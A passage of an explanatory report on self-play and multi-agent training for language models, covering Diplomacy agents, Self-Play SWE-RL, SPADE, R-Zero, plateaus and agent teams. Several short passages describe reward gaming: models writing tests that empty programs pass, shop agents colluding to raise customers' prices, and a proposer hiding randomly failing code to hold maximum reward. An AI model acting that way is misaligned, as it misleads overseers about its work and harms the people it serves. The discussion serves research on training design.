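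Two other results suggest that DORA scored low because of conflicting conventions rather than weak play. A lone SearchBot would hardly have done so badly against six copies of DORA if DORA were weak. And when Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA a second time with a different random seed, the two versions scored only 3.2% and 7.5% when each played alone among six copies of the other. The same method had produced two versions that played well among their own copies but could not work together. DORA could still do well among some outsiders, scoring 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent that imitates people.

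In the 2022 study, Bakhtin and colleagues organized a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people. DORA scored 13%, slightly below average, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. An agent called Diplodocus-High ranked first with 27%. The standard errors were three and four points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two agents, but the errors were too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players.

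Diplodocus also learned through self-play, but with a penalty for straying from human habits. In training, each player $i$ maximized

$$u_i - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score and $\tau_i$ is a model of how people choose their orders. The second term measures how far the player's own choices $\pi_i$ depart from that model, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. With $\lambda$ at zero, the players would care only about winning. With a very large $\lambda$, they would simply imitate people. Bakhtin and colleagues varied $\lambda$ during training to represent different kinds of player, then had the agent itself play with a small value.

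A language model after pretraining resembles the agents that started from human play more than it resembles DORA. It has already learned English and that people often split things evenly. That should prevent the worst failures, but a human starting point may not be enough. One agent that started from human play and then trained by unrestricted self-play drifted away from the way people play as training went on. Against a mixed group of agents, it scored 15%, barely more than DORA's 13%. Keeping the part that proposes moves fixed during self-play raised the score to 20%, and Diplodocus-High scored 28%.

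GRPO's penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model has the same mathematical form as the one in Diplodocus. If developers use self-play to train agents that deal with people, this penalty would have to preserve shared conventions as well as stabilize training. A strong penalty could keep the agent from drifting away from those conventions, but it would limit how far the agent could move beyond human practice.

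### Software, research and business

Few kinds of work meet all four conditions:

| Condition | Software | Research | Running a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule for success | Tests, which can miss what the user wanted | Only when the goal is a score | Profit, but often months later |
| Free and perfect resets | Usually | For some computer experiments | No |
| Opponent at the agent's level | Only if developers create one | Only if developers create one | Real rivals, of any strength |
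| Unexploitable play is good play | Partly, in security | No | No |

Software development is the language task most like a game. An agent can copy a project, try ten different edits and keep the best, much as AlphaZero tries out moves before choosing one. Debugging has no opponent, but developers can create one by training one role to plant bugs and another to find them. Computer security already has opponents, since an attacker gains what a defender loses. A server that nobody can break into is valuable in itself, as long as it still serves its users.

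The tests become a bigger weakness once a model sets its own tasks. If the model writes both the exercise and its test, it may write tests that an empty program would pass. A solver that submits empty programs then gets a perfect score, and nothing in the training loop reveals the mistake. Self-play in chess avoids this problem because neither player can change the rules.

In research, the facts under study don't adapt to the researcher, so any opponent has to be another researcher or a reviewer. An author can satisfy a hostile reviewer by claiming very little. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied responded to criticism in much the same way. If developers trained an author and a reviewer against each other, they could end up with papers that are impossible to fault but useless.

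A business has rivals, but it also has customers and suppliers who gain when it does well. A shop that sold everything at cost would be nearly impossible to undercut, but it would never earn a profit. Competing copies of a model might instead collude, as some of the models in the vending simulation did. Both shops would then earn more, which self-play would reward, while their customers paid higher prices. Anyone who wanted an agent to run an honest business would have to build honesty into the reward.

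AlphaZero could discover chess openings through self-play because they follow from the rules of chess. A model has to learn tax law and shoppers' tastes from data or from contact with the world, because it can't work them out by playing through a set of rules by itself.

### Is self-play a missing stage?

Noam Brown built the first superhuman programs for no-limit poker, worked on both Diplomacy studies and now researches multi-agent systems at OpenAI. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he compares the stages of development of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, with those of language models. AlphaGo first learned from human games, as language models learn from internet text. It then used tree search to spend more computing power on each move, much as reasoning models spend more on each answer. Finally, self-play took it from roughly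 human strength to far above it. Brown says that language models don't have this last stage yet, and that it is tempting to conclude that adding it would lead to superintelligence.

Brown disagrees with this conclusion. *Lecture 06* (2025), notes on a lecture he gave at Berkeley that October, reports his view that people's intuitions about self-play are overfitted to games such as Go and chess. In machine learning, a model is overfitted if it matches its training examples too closely to do well on others. Brown means that people have drawn a general rule from a class of games with unusually convenient mathematics.

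Poker shows the problem even within two-player zero-sum games. A minimax strategy guarantees that a player won't lose on average, but it wins less from a weak opponent than a strategy that targets the opponent's mistakes. If someone folds whenever they face a bluff, the most profitable response is to bluff constantly, although this exposes the player to a counter-strategy. The lecture notes suggest that people may really want the best response to the population of players they will actually meet. BRBot, an agent in the Diplomacy tournament, was built on roughly this idea. It trained to respond to imitations of human players and scored 23%, much better than DORA.

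Brown came to think that an agent playing Diplomacy must adapt to the people around it. He compares this to joining a table where everyone is speaking French, where it makes little sense to keep speaking English. But AI systems are poor at adapting quickly. By his account, a good poker player can work out how an opponent plays within about a dozen hands, while the programs of the mid-2010s needed about 10,000.

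In mathematics, developers could train one model to pose problems that another cannot solve, which would be a two-player zero-sum game. But Brown points out that the first model could win by asking for products of 30-digit numbers, which are hard for a language model and teach it little of interest. Von Neumann's theorem would still apply, and training might even find the minimax strategy, but developers don't want a model that is good at this game. Rewarding the first model for problems that the second sometimes solves removes the impossible ones, but it does not ensure that the rest are worth learning from.

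Brown's argument shows that self-play's success in Go does not guarantee success elsewhere, but not that self-play will fail there. Six-player poker lacks the guarantee that holds for two-player zero-sum games, yet self-play produced superhuman programs for it, probably because players have little reason to cooperate. Brown says only that self-play will be harder outside those games, and that researchers must first decide what the models should be optimizing.

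Language models are also closer to AlphaZero than the comparison of stages suggests. AlphaZero used search during training, and its network learned from what the search found. RL on checkable tasks does something similar when it reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. Models trained this way already learn from their own attempts, but they lack a source of new challenges that grows harder by itself.

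*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) offers a way to describe such a source. It calls a system open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if the system's output is both novel and learnable. The output is novel if an observer who stops studying it finds later output harder and harder to predict. It is learnable if studying more of the past output makes later output easier to predict.

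Random noise fails this test because studying it doesn't help, and an endless series of multiplication problems fails because it stops being novel once the observer has learned the method. AlphaZero's games during training could meet both conditions for a human expert, at least until the program's improvement levels off, but only within one game. The definition doesn't require usefulness, so an endless supply of new and learnable puzzles could satisfy it without making anyone better at running a shop.

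### Silver's bet on experience

Karpathy has also said that language models have no equivalent of self-play. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make the boldest case for learning without human data. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* summarizes their 2025 essay on the "Era of Experience". They predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience, and that this experience will eventually far outweigh the human data used in today's systems. Their agents would use world models and keep adapting for months or years.

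Silver thinks that human knowledge fundamentally limits the models built on it. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, he told Wired that human data is like a fossil fuel that provided an amazing shortcut, while systems that learn for themselves are a renewable source. AlphaZero is his best evidence. It learned without human games, yet within eight hours it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

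But experience is much broader than self-play. An agent that learns from real experiments doesn't need an opponent, while one that learns only from copies of itself may get no new information about the world. The essay's programme also includes continual learning and world models, so if it succeeded, it would be unclear which part was responsible.

Karpathy disputes the hope that AI systems can learn from scratch. In his interview with Patel, he notes that a zebra can run within minutes of birth because of evolution, not reinforcement learning. He regards pretraining on human text as a crude but practical substitute for evolution, one that gives a model a starting point for learning from experience. Silver could reply that starting from human data can also limit what a model learns later. The choice between these views depends partly on how far a model can move beyond the habits it picks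 up from that data.

Silver founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to test his view. The company aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)* reports that it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, from investors including Nvidia, Google and the British government's AI fund.

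*AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ineffable Intelligence chose Google Cloud to supply its computing. In September, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company had hired six senior people and planned to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Money, staff and processors are evidence of investors' confidence in Silver, but they don't show whether those methods work outside games.

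### Exceeding human knowledge and working alone

Silver's argument is about whether AI can know more than people do, but an agent can become much more autonomous without doing so. For example, keeping a company's accounts for a year requires no knowledge that accountants lack. The agent has to apply ordinary rules thousands of times, notice its own errors and remember decisions it made months earlier. Human examples may be a poor way to teach an agent to keep this up for a year, but they already contain the knowledge it needs.

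AlphaZero learned through self-play to play chess better than any person, but its task requires no subgoals outside the game, and it cannot do any other job. Its skill in one domain did not give it the breadth that autonomy requires. Meanwhile, developers of open models have built capable agents without reporting any self-play.

Exceeding human knowledge may not require self-play. A program that scores algorithms by their running time can give a higher score to one that is faster than anything people have written, so ordinary RL could in principle discover it. AlphaZero needed an opponent because chess is a two-player game, but it surpassed people because its reward did not depend on human judgement.

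Self-play could still matter for autonomy as a source of practice. People have written down plenty of solved exercises but few complete records of projects that lasted months, including the false starts. A proposer that kept inventing longer projects, each just within the solver's reach, would provide the missing practice. It would need to invent projects that resemble real work and have a reliable way to judge the finished ones. Self-play may also be especially useful for jobs where someone is trying to defeat the agent, such as defending a computer network. For most other jobs, a varied set of realistic tasks from any source could serve the same purpose.

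## What has self-play achieved in language models?

Self-play has improved language models of up to about 32 billion weights on short tasks that a program can check. In the best experiments, it also improved models more than RL training on human-made tasks did. But the gains usually level off, often because the model proposing tasks drifts towards ones that are hard and useless. None of the main experiments involved work that takes a person days.

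### What the proposer earns

In each round, the solver attempts each of the proposer's tasks several times and earns rewards for correct answers, as in ordinary RL. The proposer's reward usually depends on how often the solver succeeded, and researchers have set different target success rates.

Absolute Zero and R-Zero, both from 2025, illustrate the choice. In Absolute Zero, a single model invents small programming tasks and then solves them, and a computer runs the code to find the correct answers. R-Zero trains two copies of a base model separately, one as proposer and one as solver. If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposers' rewards are

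$$r_{\text{Absolute Zero}} = \begin{cases} 1-s & \text{if } 0<s<1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{R-Zero}} = 1-2\left|s-\tfrac12\right|$$

| Solver's success rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |

Absolute Zero therefore rewards its proposer more for the harder task, while R-Zero rewards its proposer more for the easier one. R-Zero's target wastes less practice. When the solver's true success rate is 25%, about 10% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, whereas at 50%, fewer than 1% of groups have identical results. But the solver has more room to improve on a task that it fails three times in four.

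Both formulas measure only difficulty, so neither answers Noam Brown's objection that a task can be hard without being worth learning from.

### Breaking and repairing software

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most relevant to agents. The researchers trained one model both to plant bugs in real software and to repair them. They started from a version of Meta's 32-billion-weight Code World Model that had not yet gone through its own RL stage. For each project, they gave the model only a sandbox containing the code and its dependencies, without bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

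As proposer, the model explores a project, works out how to run its tests and submits two changes. The first breaks the code, and the second deletes or weakens the tests that would expose the bug. For example, it might remove the code that applies discounts in a shop's software, along with a test that a 10% discount reduces a $50 order to $45. As solver, the model receives the broken project and the second change in reverse, which shows the original tests, and has to write code that passes them. Before marking, the original test files replace any that the solver has edited, so it can't pass by rewriting the tests.

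A bug has to pass several automatic checks before the solver sees it. Tests that passed on the original code must fail on the broken code, for instance. Every file in the change must also matter, so the system restores each one separately and confirms that at least one failing test then passes. The proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails a check} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1 \\ 1-1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

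A bug that the solver repairs in 25% of attempts earns 0.55, and one it repairs in half earns 0.1. The formula seems to favour bugs that the solver almost never repairs, but the small number of attempts prevents this. If the true success rate is $p$ and the solver makes eight attempts, the expected reward is

$$1-1.8p-1.8(1-p)^8$$

When the solver succeeds 5% of the time, all eight attempts usually fail and the expected reward is −0.28. The expected reward peaks at 0.37, when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time.

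The system also makes new tasks from failed repairs. It adds the solver's unsuccessful change to the broken project, and the new task is to repair the result. This resembles how human programmers introduce new bugs while fixing old ones. Wei and colleagues stopped after one layer of failed repairs because further layers would increasingly repeat existing bugs.

After 150 training steps, the model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 harder ones. Wei and colleagues also trained the same base model by ordinary RL, using the same sandboxes and settings but with human-written or human-curated issue descriptions and tests. The self-play model stayed ahead of this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training. Its self-play training included no bug reports in ordinary language, which both benchmarks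 use, so its skill carried over to a different kind of instruction.

The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is about two points, so a small lead at any one checkpoint is weak evidence. A lead throughout training on two benchmarks is harder to attribute to chance, though neighbouring checkpoints are not independent. Later audits found flaws in both benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Such flaws make the scores less trustworthy, but they should affect the comparison less, because both models started from the same weights and were scored on the same tests.

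Further experiments by Wei and colleagues give mixed evidence about why self-play helped. Training the model only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play runs worked less well than having it also invent new bugs during training. Training it only to plant bugs made it worse at fixing them. But removing the success rate from the proposer's reward, so that every valid bug earned the same reward, made almost no difference. This doesn't fit well with the usual explanation, that self-play works by rewarding tasks of the right difficulty. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate measured over only eight attempts is too noisy for the proposer to learn from. The two roles share weights, so the bugs still change as the solver improves, and practice at planting bugs may teach the model how software fits together.

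The proposer's instructions mattered more. When Wei and colleagues only asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It learned more when they told it to remove large pieces of code, and more still when it could also undo old improvements from a project's history. The method uses human-written software, a record of past human fixes and a person's idea of what makes a good bug, though it needs no human-written exercises.

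### Documents, games and tools

Wei and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why they began with real projects. A person alone with a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language, but not what programmers have built with it. Absolute Zero has the same limitation. SPICE, another method from 2025, addresses it by having the proposer draw its questions from a large collection of documents. When only the proposer can read the document, it can ask about things the solver doesn't know, and the solver's answer can be checked against the text. Wei and colleagues report that SPICE improved general reasoning more than methods without documents did.

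SPIRAL uses self-play in the strict sense, with copies of a language model competing in multi-turn, zero-sum text games. This setup is close to AlphaZero's, but the training is useful only if it improves reasoning outside the games. Tool-R0 (2026) teaches a model to call software tools without any starting data. Like R-Zero, it trains two separate copies of one base model, one as the proposer and the other as the solver.

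In *SPADE*, the proposer writes a whole environment as a Python program, not just a question. It also writes a hint that describes the key idea without giving the answer. The solver plays the environment with and without the hint, and the gap between its average scores determines 40% of the proposer's reward. In one environment about audio, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it. Environments that are impossible even with the hint, or easy without it, have no gap. The other 60% of the reward is highest for environments that the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time.

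The researchers trained three Qwen3 models this way, each for 400 steps. The largest, with 30 billion weights, raised its average on eight benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3. Its scores rose by an average of about 13 points on four sets of generated puzzles, but only 3 points on the other four benchmarks, which covered mathematics contests, science questions and programming. RL on 400 human-engineered environments with adjustable difficulty reached an average of 53.0 on the eight benchmarks.

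Self-play's lead over the human-made environments also depends on the model. With the models of four and eight billion weights, the lead was less than two points, and the human-made environments gave better results on the mathematics contests. With the larger model, self-play led partly because training on the human-made environments lowered the model's contest scores below their starting level. Self-play also needed more computing for the same number of updates. The solver played each environment 64 times for practice and another 16 times with a hint, which is a quarter more plays, and writing the environments took further computing.

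The researchers also had the proposer write simulated software tools and give the solver three to five instructions, one after another. This raised the 30-billion-weight model's average from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use. The model gained 5.7 points on a second tool-use benchmark and 3.6 on a third, with larger gains on benchmarks that resembled the practice tasks. These results show that self-play can teach tool use, but not that it is the best way to do so, because the comparisons with rival methods use published scores from systems with different base models and training budgets.

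### Starting from random weights

All these methods begin with a model that has already learned from human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead began with two small transformers with random weights. One, the generator, wrote short programs, a computer ran them, and the other, the learner, practised predicting the output one byte at a time. Neither network trained on text, images or other real-world data.

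To set the generator's reward, Cowsik and colleagues calculate how the learner's weights would have to change to predict a new sequence better, then compare that change with how the weights have moved since the halfway point of training so far. A sequence the learner has mastered requires almost no change, and random noise requires changes in unrelated directions, so both receive little reward. The researchers had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but this would have rewarded noise.

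The learner's predictions of real text, images, speech and music improved steadily as the computing power $C$ increased. The average loss followed a power law,

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is a minimum that more computing would not remove. Programs chosen at random from the same space produced much slower progress. The generator had found a program that outputs the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while random selection would need more than 53,000 rounds on average.

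This experiment was far from a test of agents. The models had fewer than 25 million weights, and on text and code they did worse than models trained on sequences from artificial grammars. Cowsik and colleagues also chose the training settings using the loss on real text and DNA, which gave the training a little information about real data. The experiment is most useful for the distinction they draw between general patterns and facts about a particular world. A model can discover patterns such as copying and nesting, which occur in many kinds of data, by running programs, but it has to learn facts about a particular world from that world.

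### Why the gains level off

Several self-play methods have stopped improving early. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that R-Zero's overall performance peaked early and then declined, and that Absolute Zero's proposer tended to write trivial programs that return their input unchanged. In the self-training experiment that Yu and colleagues describe, a smaller model's average score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 but levelled off after three rounds.

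The most careful measurement of a plateau is in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026). They used a fixed set of 3,323 target problems, from school to undergraduate level, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The solver and proposer both started from a seven-billion-weight model already trained to write Lean proofs. For each unsolved target, the proposer wrote a simpler related problem for the solver to practise on.

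When its reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the proposer eventually learned to write needlessly complicated theorems. More than 80% of its problems had conclusions of the form "this or that or the other", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove more of these problems than before, which gave it more to practise on, but it made slower progress on the targets. When Bailey and colleagues also stopped showing the proposer the unsolved targets, self-play did no better than ordinary RL.

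Wei and colleagues explain why a capable enough proposer can always exploit a reward like this. If the reward is highest when the solver succeeds 26% of the time, the proposer can plant code that fails at random 74% of the time and hide the change so well that the solver can't find it. The solver then can't improve, and the proposer keeps getting the maximum reward indefinitely. A proposer can get a similar result without hiding anything by using Brown's long multiplications and adding digits whenever the solver improves. Wei and colleagues therefore advise against running this kind of self-play to its limit.

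The solver can also keep self-play from helping. Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, an RL method that, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group. CISPO soon made the solver give nearly the same answer each time it tried a problem. Most problems then had a success rate of either 0 or 1, so the proposer received no reward, and self-play did no better than CISPO alone.

### When the model marks its own work

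Lean can reject a false proof no matter how confident the model is. R-Zero has no such checker and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Suppose the solver makes the same mistake in five of ten attempts, answers correctly in three and makes other mistakes in two. R-Zero marks the shared mistake as correct, and training makes it more probable. The measured success rate is 50%, so R-Zero's formula also gives the proposer its maximum reward for this question. A few rounds later, the solver may make the mistake every time, and R-Zero would score it as 100% correct.

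Liu and colleagues trace the difference to a gap between checking and generating. A model with limited computing power can teach itself more easily if making and checking exercises takes less effort than solving them. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A proposer can choose the primes, set the product as a problem and check any answer instantly. Liu and colleagues say the gap is usually large in mathematics, very small in correcting grammar and possibly reversed in healthcare, where suggesting a treatment may be easier than judging whether it was right. If the gap is reversed, the model's own judgment is a poor basis for training it.

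They also offer a way to describe what good practice data contains. Take all the models $P$ that fit within a given size and computing budget, and find the one that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the model's description, and the second term is the model's average surprise when it predicts the data $X$. At the minimum, the first term measures the structure that a model of that size could learn, and the second measures the randomness left over for that model. A thousand copies of one sum have little of either, and a list of random digits has only randomness. Good practice data has a lot of structure that the solver can learn but hasn't yet. Liu and colleagues argue that self-play keeps working only if each round produces more of this learnable structure.

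To achieve this, they propose feeding the solver's improvements back into the proposer and checker, giving the model more weights or thinking time as the tasks get richer, and bringing in outside information. The results for *SPADE* support bringing in outside information. Its proposer normally gets newly sampled documents each time it writes environments. Without them, it wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row, and a standard measure of diversity fell from 68 effectively different environments per hundred to 4.

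Still, the argument for outside information is weaker where rules determine the answers. Cowsik and colleagues note that the program that trained AlphaZero is far smaller than the trained network, which stores the results of training. A model could likewise keep learning mathematics from a fixed set of rules for a long time. Liu and colleagues' measure also depends on the learner's budget and is hard to calculate for a large model, so it is more useful for explaining plateaus than for predicting them.

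Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, prove a more hopeful result for mathematics. They model theorems as a network in which related theorems are linked, and the proposer takes random steps from theorems the solver has already proved. If the network is well connected and training has the effects they assume, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially. Because that number includes trivial and artificial theorems, Chen and Li developed a second method, in which the proposer looks for steps that make the collection of theorems more diverse.

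### Adding a little human guidance

Bailey and colleagues reduced the drift by adding a third role, the Guide, which is a copy of the initial model with some extra training to output scores in a readable format. The Guide scores each new problem from 0 to 1 for being related to its target and clearly stated. The proposer's reward is this score times $1-s$, where $s$ is the problem's success rate, but it gets no reward for problems that are unsolved or among the easiest 30% of the batch. At a success rate of 25%, a clean problem with a score of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.6, while a convoluted one with a score of 0.1 gets 0.075.

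With the Guide, the proposer's theorems stayed about as short and simple as the targets. The solver passed the fitted ceiling of the best RL baseline in fewer than 80 rounds. After about 200 rounds, it had solved more of the 3,323 problems than a model almost 100 times its size solved with four attempts at each. But much of the benefit came from giving the proposer unsolved targets to work towards. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and the fitting procedure alone can shift these figures by about 1.1 points.

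The Guide also depends on people. Bailey and colleagues wrote its scoring instructions after a long trial run in which they read the proposer's problems, looked for flaws and told the Guide to give flawed problems lower scores. This takes far less work than writing thousands of problems. But the Guide stays fixed during training, and the researchers expect that harder targets would require a Guide that learns which stepping stones help.

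Examples can guide a proposer too. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* is one of several methods that use real data to keep generated tasks grounded. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 tasks each to test how examples affect diversity. Without examples, even the most varied set contained the equivalent of only 12 distinct kinds of task. Prompts that drew on a whole pool of 175 existing tasks raised this to 29, more than the 20 in the pool itself. They measured only how varied the tasks were and did not train a solver on them.

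For work that no program can check, the guidance may have to include marking criteria. Yu and colleagues gave AI judges 150 cases designed to mislead them through length, formatting or a confident tone. Written criteria raised the share of cases in which DeepSeek-V3.2 preferred the right answer from 36% to 75%, and the share for GPT-5.1 from 54% to 75%. Judges may make fewer errors in ordinary use, because these cases were deliberately difficult. During training, however, a solver would gradually learn to produce the kinds of answers that the judge wrongly prefers.

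### Size, length, compute and ceilings

| Experiment | Largest model | Typical task | How well the baseline matched | Sign of a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 32 billion weights | Repairing one software issue | Same steps and settings | Too short to tell (150 steps) |
| *SPADE* | 30 billion weights | A puzzle, or a few tool instructions | Same updates, but fewer plays | Too short to tell (400 steps) |
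| Bailey and colleagues | 7 billion weights | One formal proof | Same number of generated texts | Fitted limit of 67.1% |
| Cowsik and colleagues | Under 25 million weights | Predicting the next byte | Same compute, but no human-made data | Fitted minimum loss |

The largest of these models has about 3% as many weights as Kimi K2. Self-play might work better in larger models, since a more capable proposer can write more complex tasks. The gains in *SPADE* grew with size, from 5.2 points at four billion weights to 8.1 at 30 billion. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and the middle one used a different mode of reasoning from the other two.

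None of the four experiments measured a time horizon. Repairing a software issue takes many steps, so better scores on that task probably reflect some of the reliability that longer work requires. But the solver always received a task with a clear end and got its result within a single attempt, unlike an agent running a shop. If the proposer wrote longer projects, each attempt would take more computation, and a mistake in the proposer's own test would waste more work.

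Self-play did better than training on human-made tasks in these comparisons, but it may need more computing. Wei and colleagues matched the number of training steps and the approximate number of tokens, but self-play also requires extra runs of the test suite to check each planted bug. Bailey and colleagues counted the texts each method generated. Their self-play run solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that the RL baseline never solved, but it generated eight million texts, while the baseline stopped at four million.

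No run showed that improvement can continue indefinitely. Wei and colleagues' model was still improving over a short run, but it could have plateaued soon afterwards. Bailey and colleagues' run was much longer, and its best-fitting curve levels off with about a third of the problems unsolved. Some of those may be impossible to prove, because an AI model checked the problem statements for errors and could have missed some. The limit also applies only to that fixed set of problems, so it does not show how far the same method could go with new ones.

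A fixed task generator might do as well as self-play if it were strong enough and kept writing tasks suited to the solver's latest failures, but these experiments only come close to testing this. Bailey and colleagues tried a fixed proposer that saw the unsolved targets, and the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote, but that proposer had only seven billion weights. *SPADE* used the much stronger GPT-5.5 to write environments, and training on these reached 53.0, compared with 58.3 for self-play. However, GPT-5.5 wrote them all in advance, without seeing how the solver was doing. Neither experiment shows that self-play would beat having a stronger model write new tasks throughout training, which a developer who already has such a model could do.

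## Does training agents to work together make them more autonomous?

Teams of agents can finish some jobs sooner than a single agent, and on hard tasks that can be scored reliably, they sometimes get results that a single agent never gets. But most of the public evidence comes from putting existing models into teams, so it is only indirect evidence of what training for teamwork would add.

### What OpenAI has said about its training

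Most of what is known comes from interviews that OpenAI's Noam Brown gave in September 2026, including *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), which covers multi-agent systems and mathematics. The newsletter Understanding AI summarizes his account. OpenAI now sometimes trains a model in an environment with other agents, gives it tools to message them, and encourages the agents to reach objectives together.

Brown said cooperation was very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, so messages from other agents disrupted their work and they tended to carry on by themselves. He attributes the later success mainly to the models becoming more general and more powerful. He had long thought that other researchers' multi-agent systems needed too much handholding to scale, whereas OpenAI's current agents decide for themselves how to divide the work.

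Rewarding each agent for its own contribution is probably another difficulty. *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (Virani, 2026) lists credit assignment among the problems that multi-agent training may need new methods to solve. Under GRPO, if ten agents share one reward and a single agent finds the bug, training also reinforces whatever the other nine were doing.

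The best-known use of such a team is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年* reports that about 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours and used some 130 billion tokens. Brown said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and mostly credited the underlying model. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI had not checked because such runs are expensive.

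His estimate could be right and the team could still have been indispensable in practice. Each agent used about 13 million tokens on average. A single agent might have had the necessary ability, but at the same pace it would have needed about a century to work through all 130 billion.

### A relative of self-play

If the agents are copies of one model, a learner's partners improve whenever it does, as in self-play, and it can discover ways of coordinating that no person demonstrated. But like DORA in Diplomacy, agents that practise only with copies of themselves could develop habits that fail with people or with other companies' agents.

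OpenAI's training lacks the rising difficulty that made self-play so productive in games, because better partners make a shared task easier. So, going by Brown's description, it is cooperative multi-agent training rather than self-play.

Training agents to work together could easily become self-play, though. If one agent splits a project into parts, assigns them to copies of itself and earns more when the parts are hard but feasible, it is close to being a proposer. If another copy earns a reward for finding faults in the result, the training also has an opponent. It isn't clear from Brown's outline whether OpenAI rewards its agents in either way, so nobody outside the company can safely claim that developers built all the leading systems of late 2026 without self-play. Under Yu and colleagues' broader definition, OpenAI probably already uses self-play.

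### When teams beat single agents

In tests described in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic found that going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, with much smaller gains beyond that, according to Understanding AI. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, which suggests that the agents beyond the first ten mostly saved time.

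Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research and Berkeley found a larger effect in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark where players must work out the rules of unfamiliar grid games without instructions. Agents in a team had no assigned roles and shared their findings through a common log. Teams of five solved 8.0% of games, while the best of five independent agents solved 2.2%. It took 33 independent agents to match the team.

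The team did use nearly twice as many tokens as the five independent agents. To test whether a longer run would do as well, Park and colleagues gave a single agent five times the usual number of actions on two games. In LP85, the team solved the last level in 65% of trials, while the single agent solved the harder levels in at most 10%. In the other game, the team solved the last level in only 3 of 20 trials (15%), and the single agent never solved it. When they instead divided one agent's normal budget among five agents, the team did worse than the single agent on both games.

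LP85 is the best evidence that communication adds more than speed. No agent working alone solved it in 64 attempts. Even if a single agent's true success rate were 4.7%, about the highest rate consistent with those failures, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only 21% of the time. But Park and colleagues chose these two games because teams did well on them, and all the team's complete solutions came from four of the 25 games. They also say newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark. Using a better model improved results far more than adding four copies of the old one, which fits Brown's view of what deserves the credit.

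A longer experiment shows how the agents build on each other's work. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours to make the smallest possible program that recognizes handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. One agent found a compact network that reused the same layer nine times, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes. They then shrank different parts of it and combined their improvements. The final program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of the independent agents and 2,461 for the best known human entry.

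### Many small teams

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, explain why a larger team is not always better. They consider tasks with an automatic scorer, where only the best result counts. If separate teams' scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ teams is

$$\mu + \sigma a_N$$

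where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

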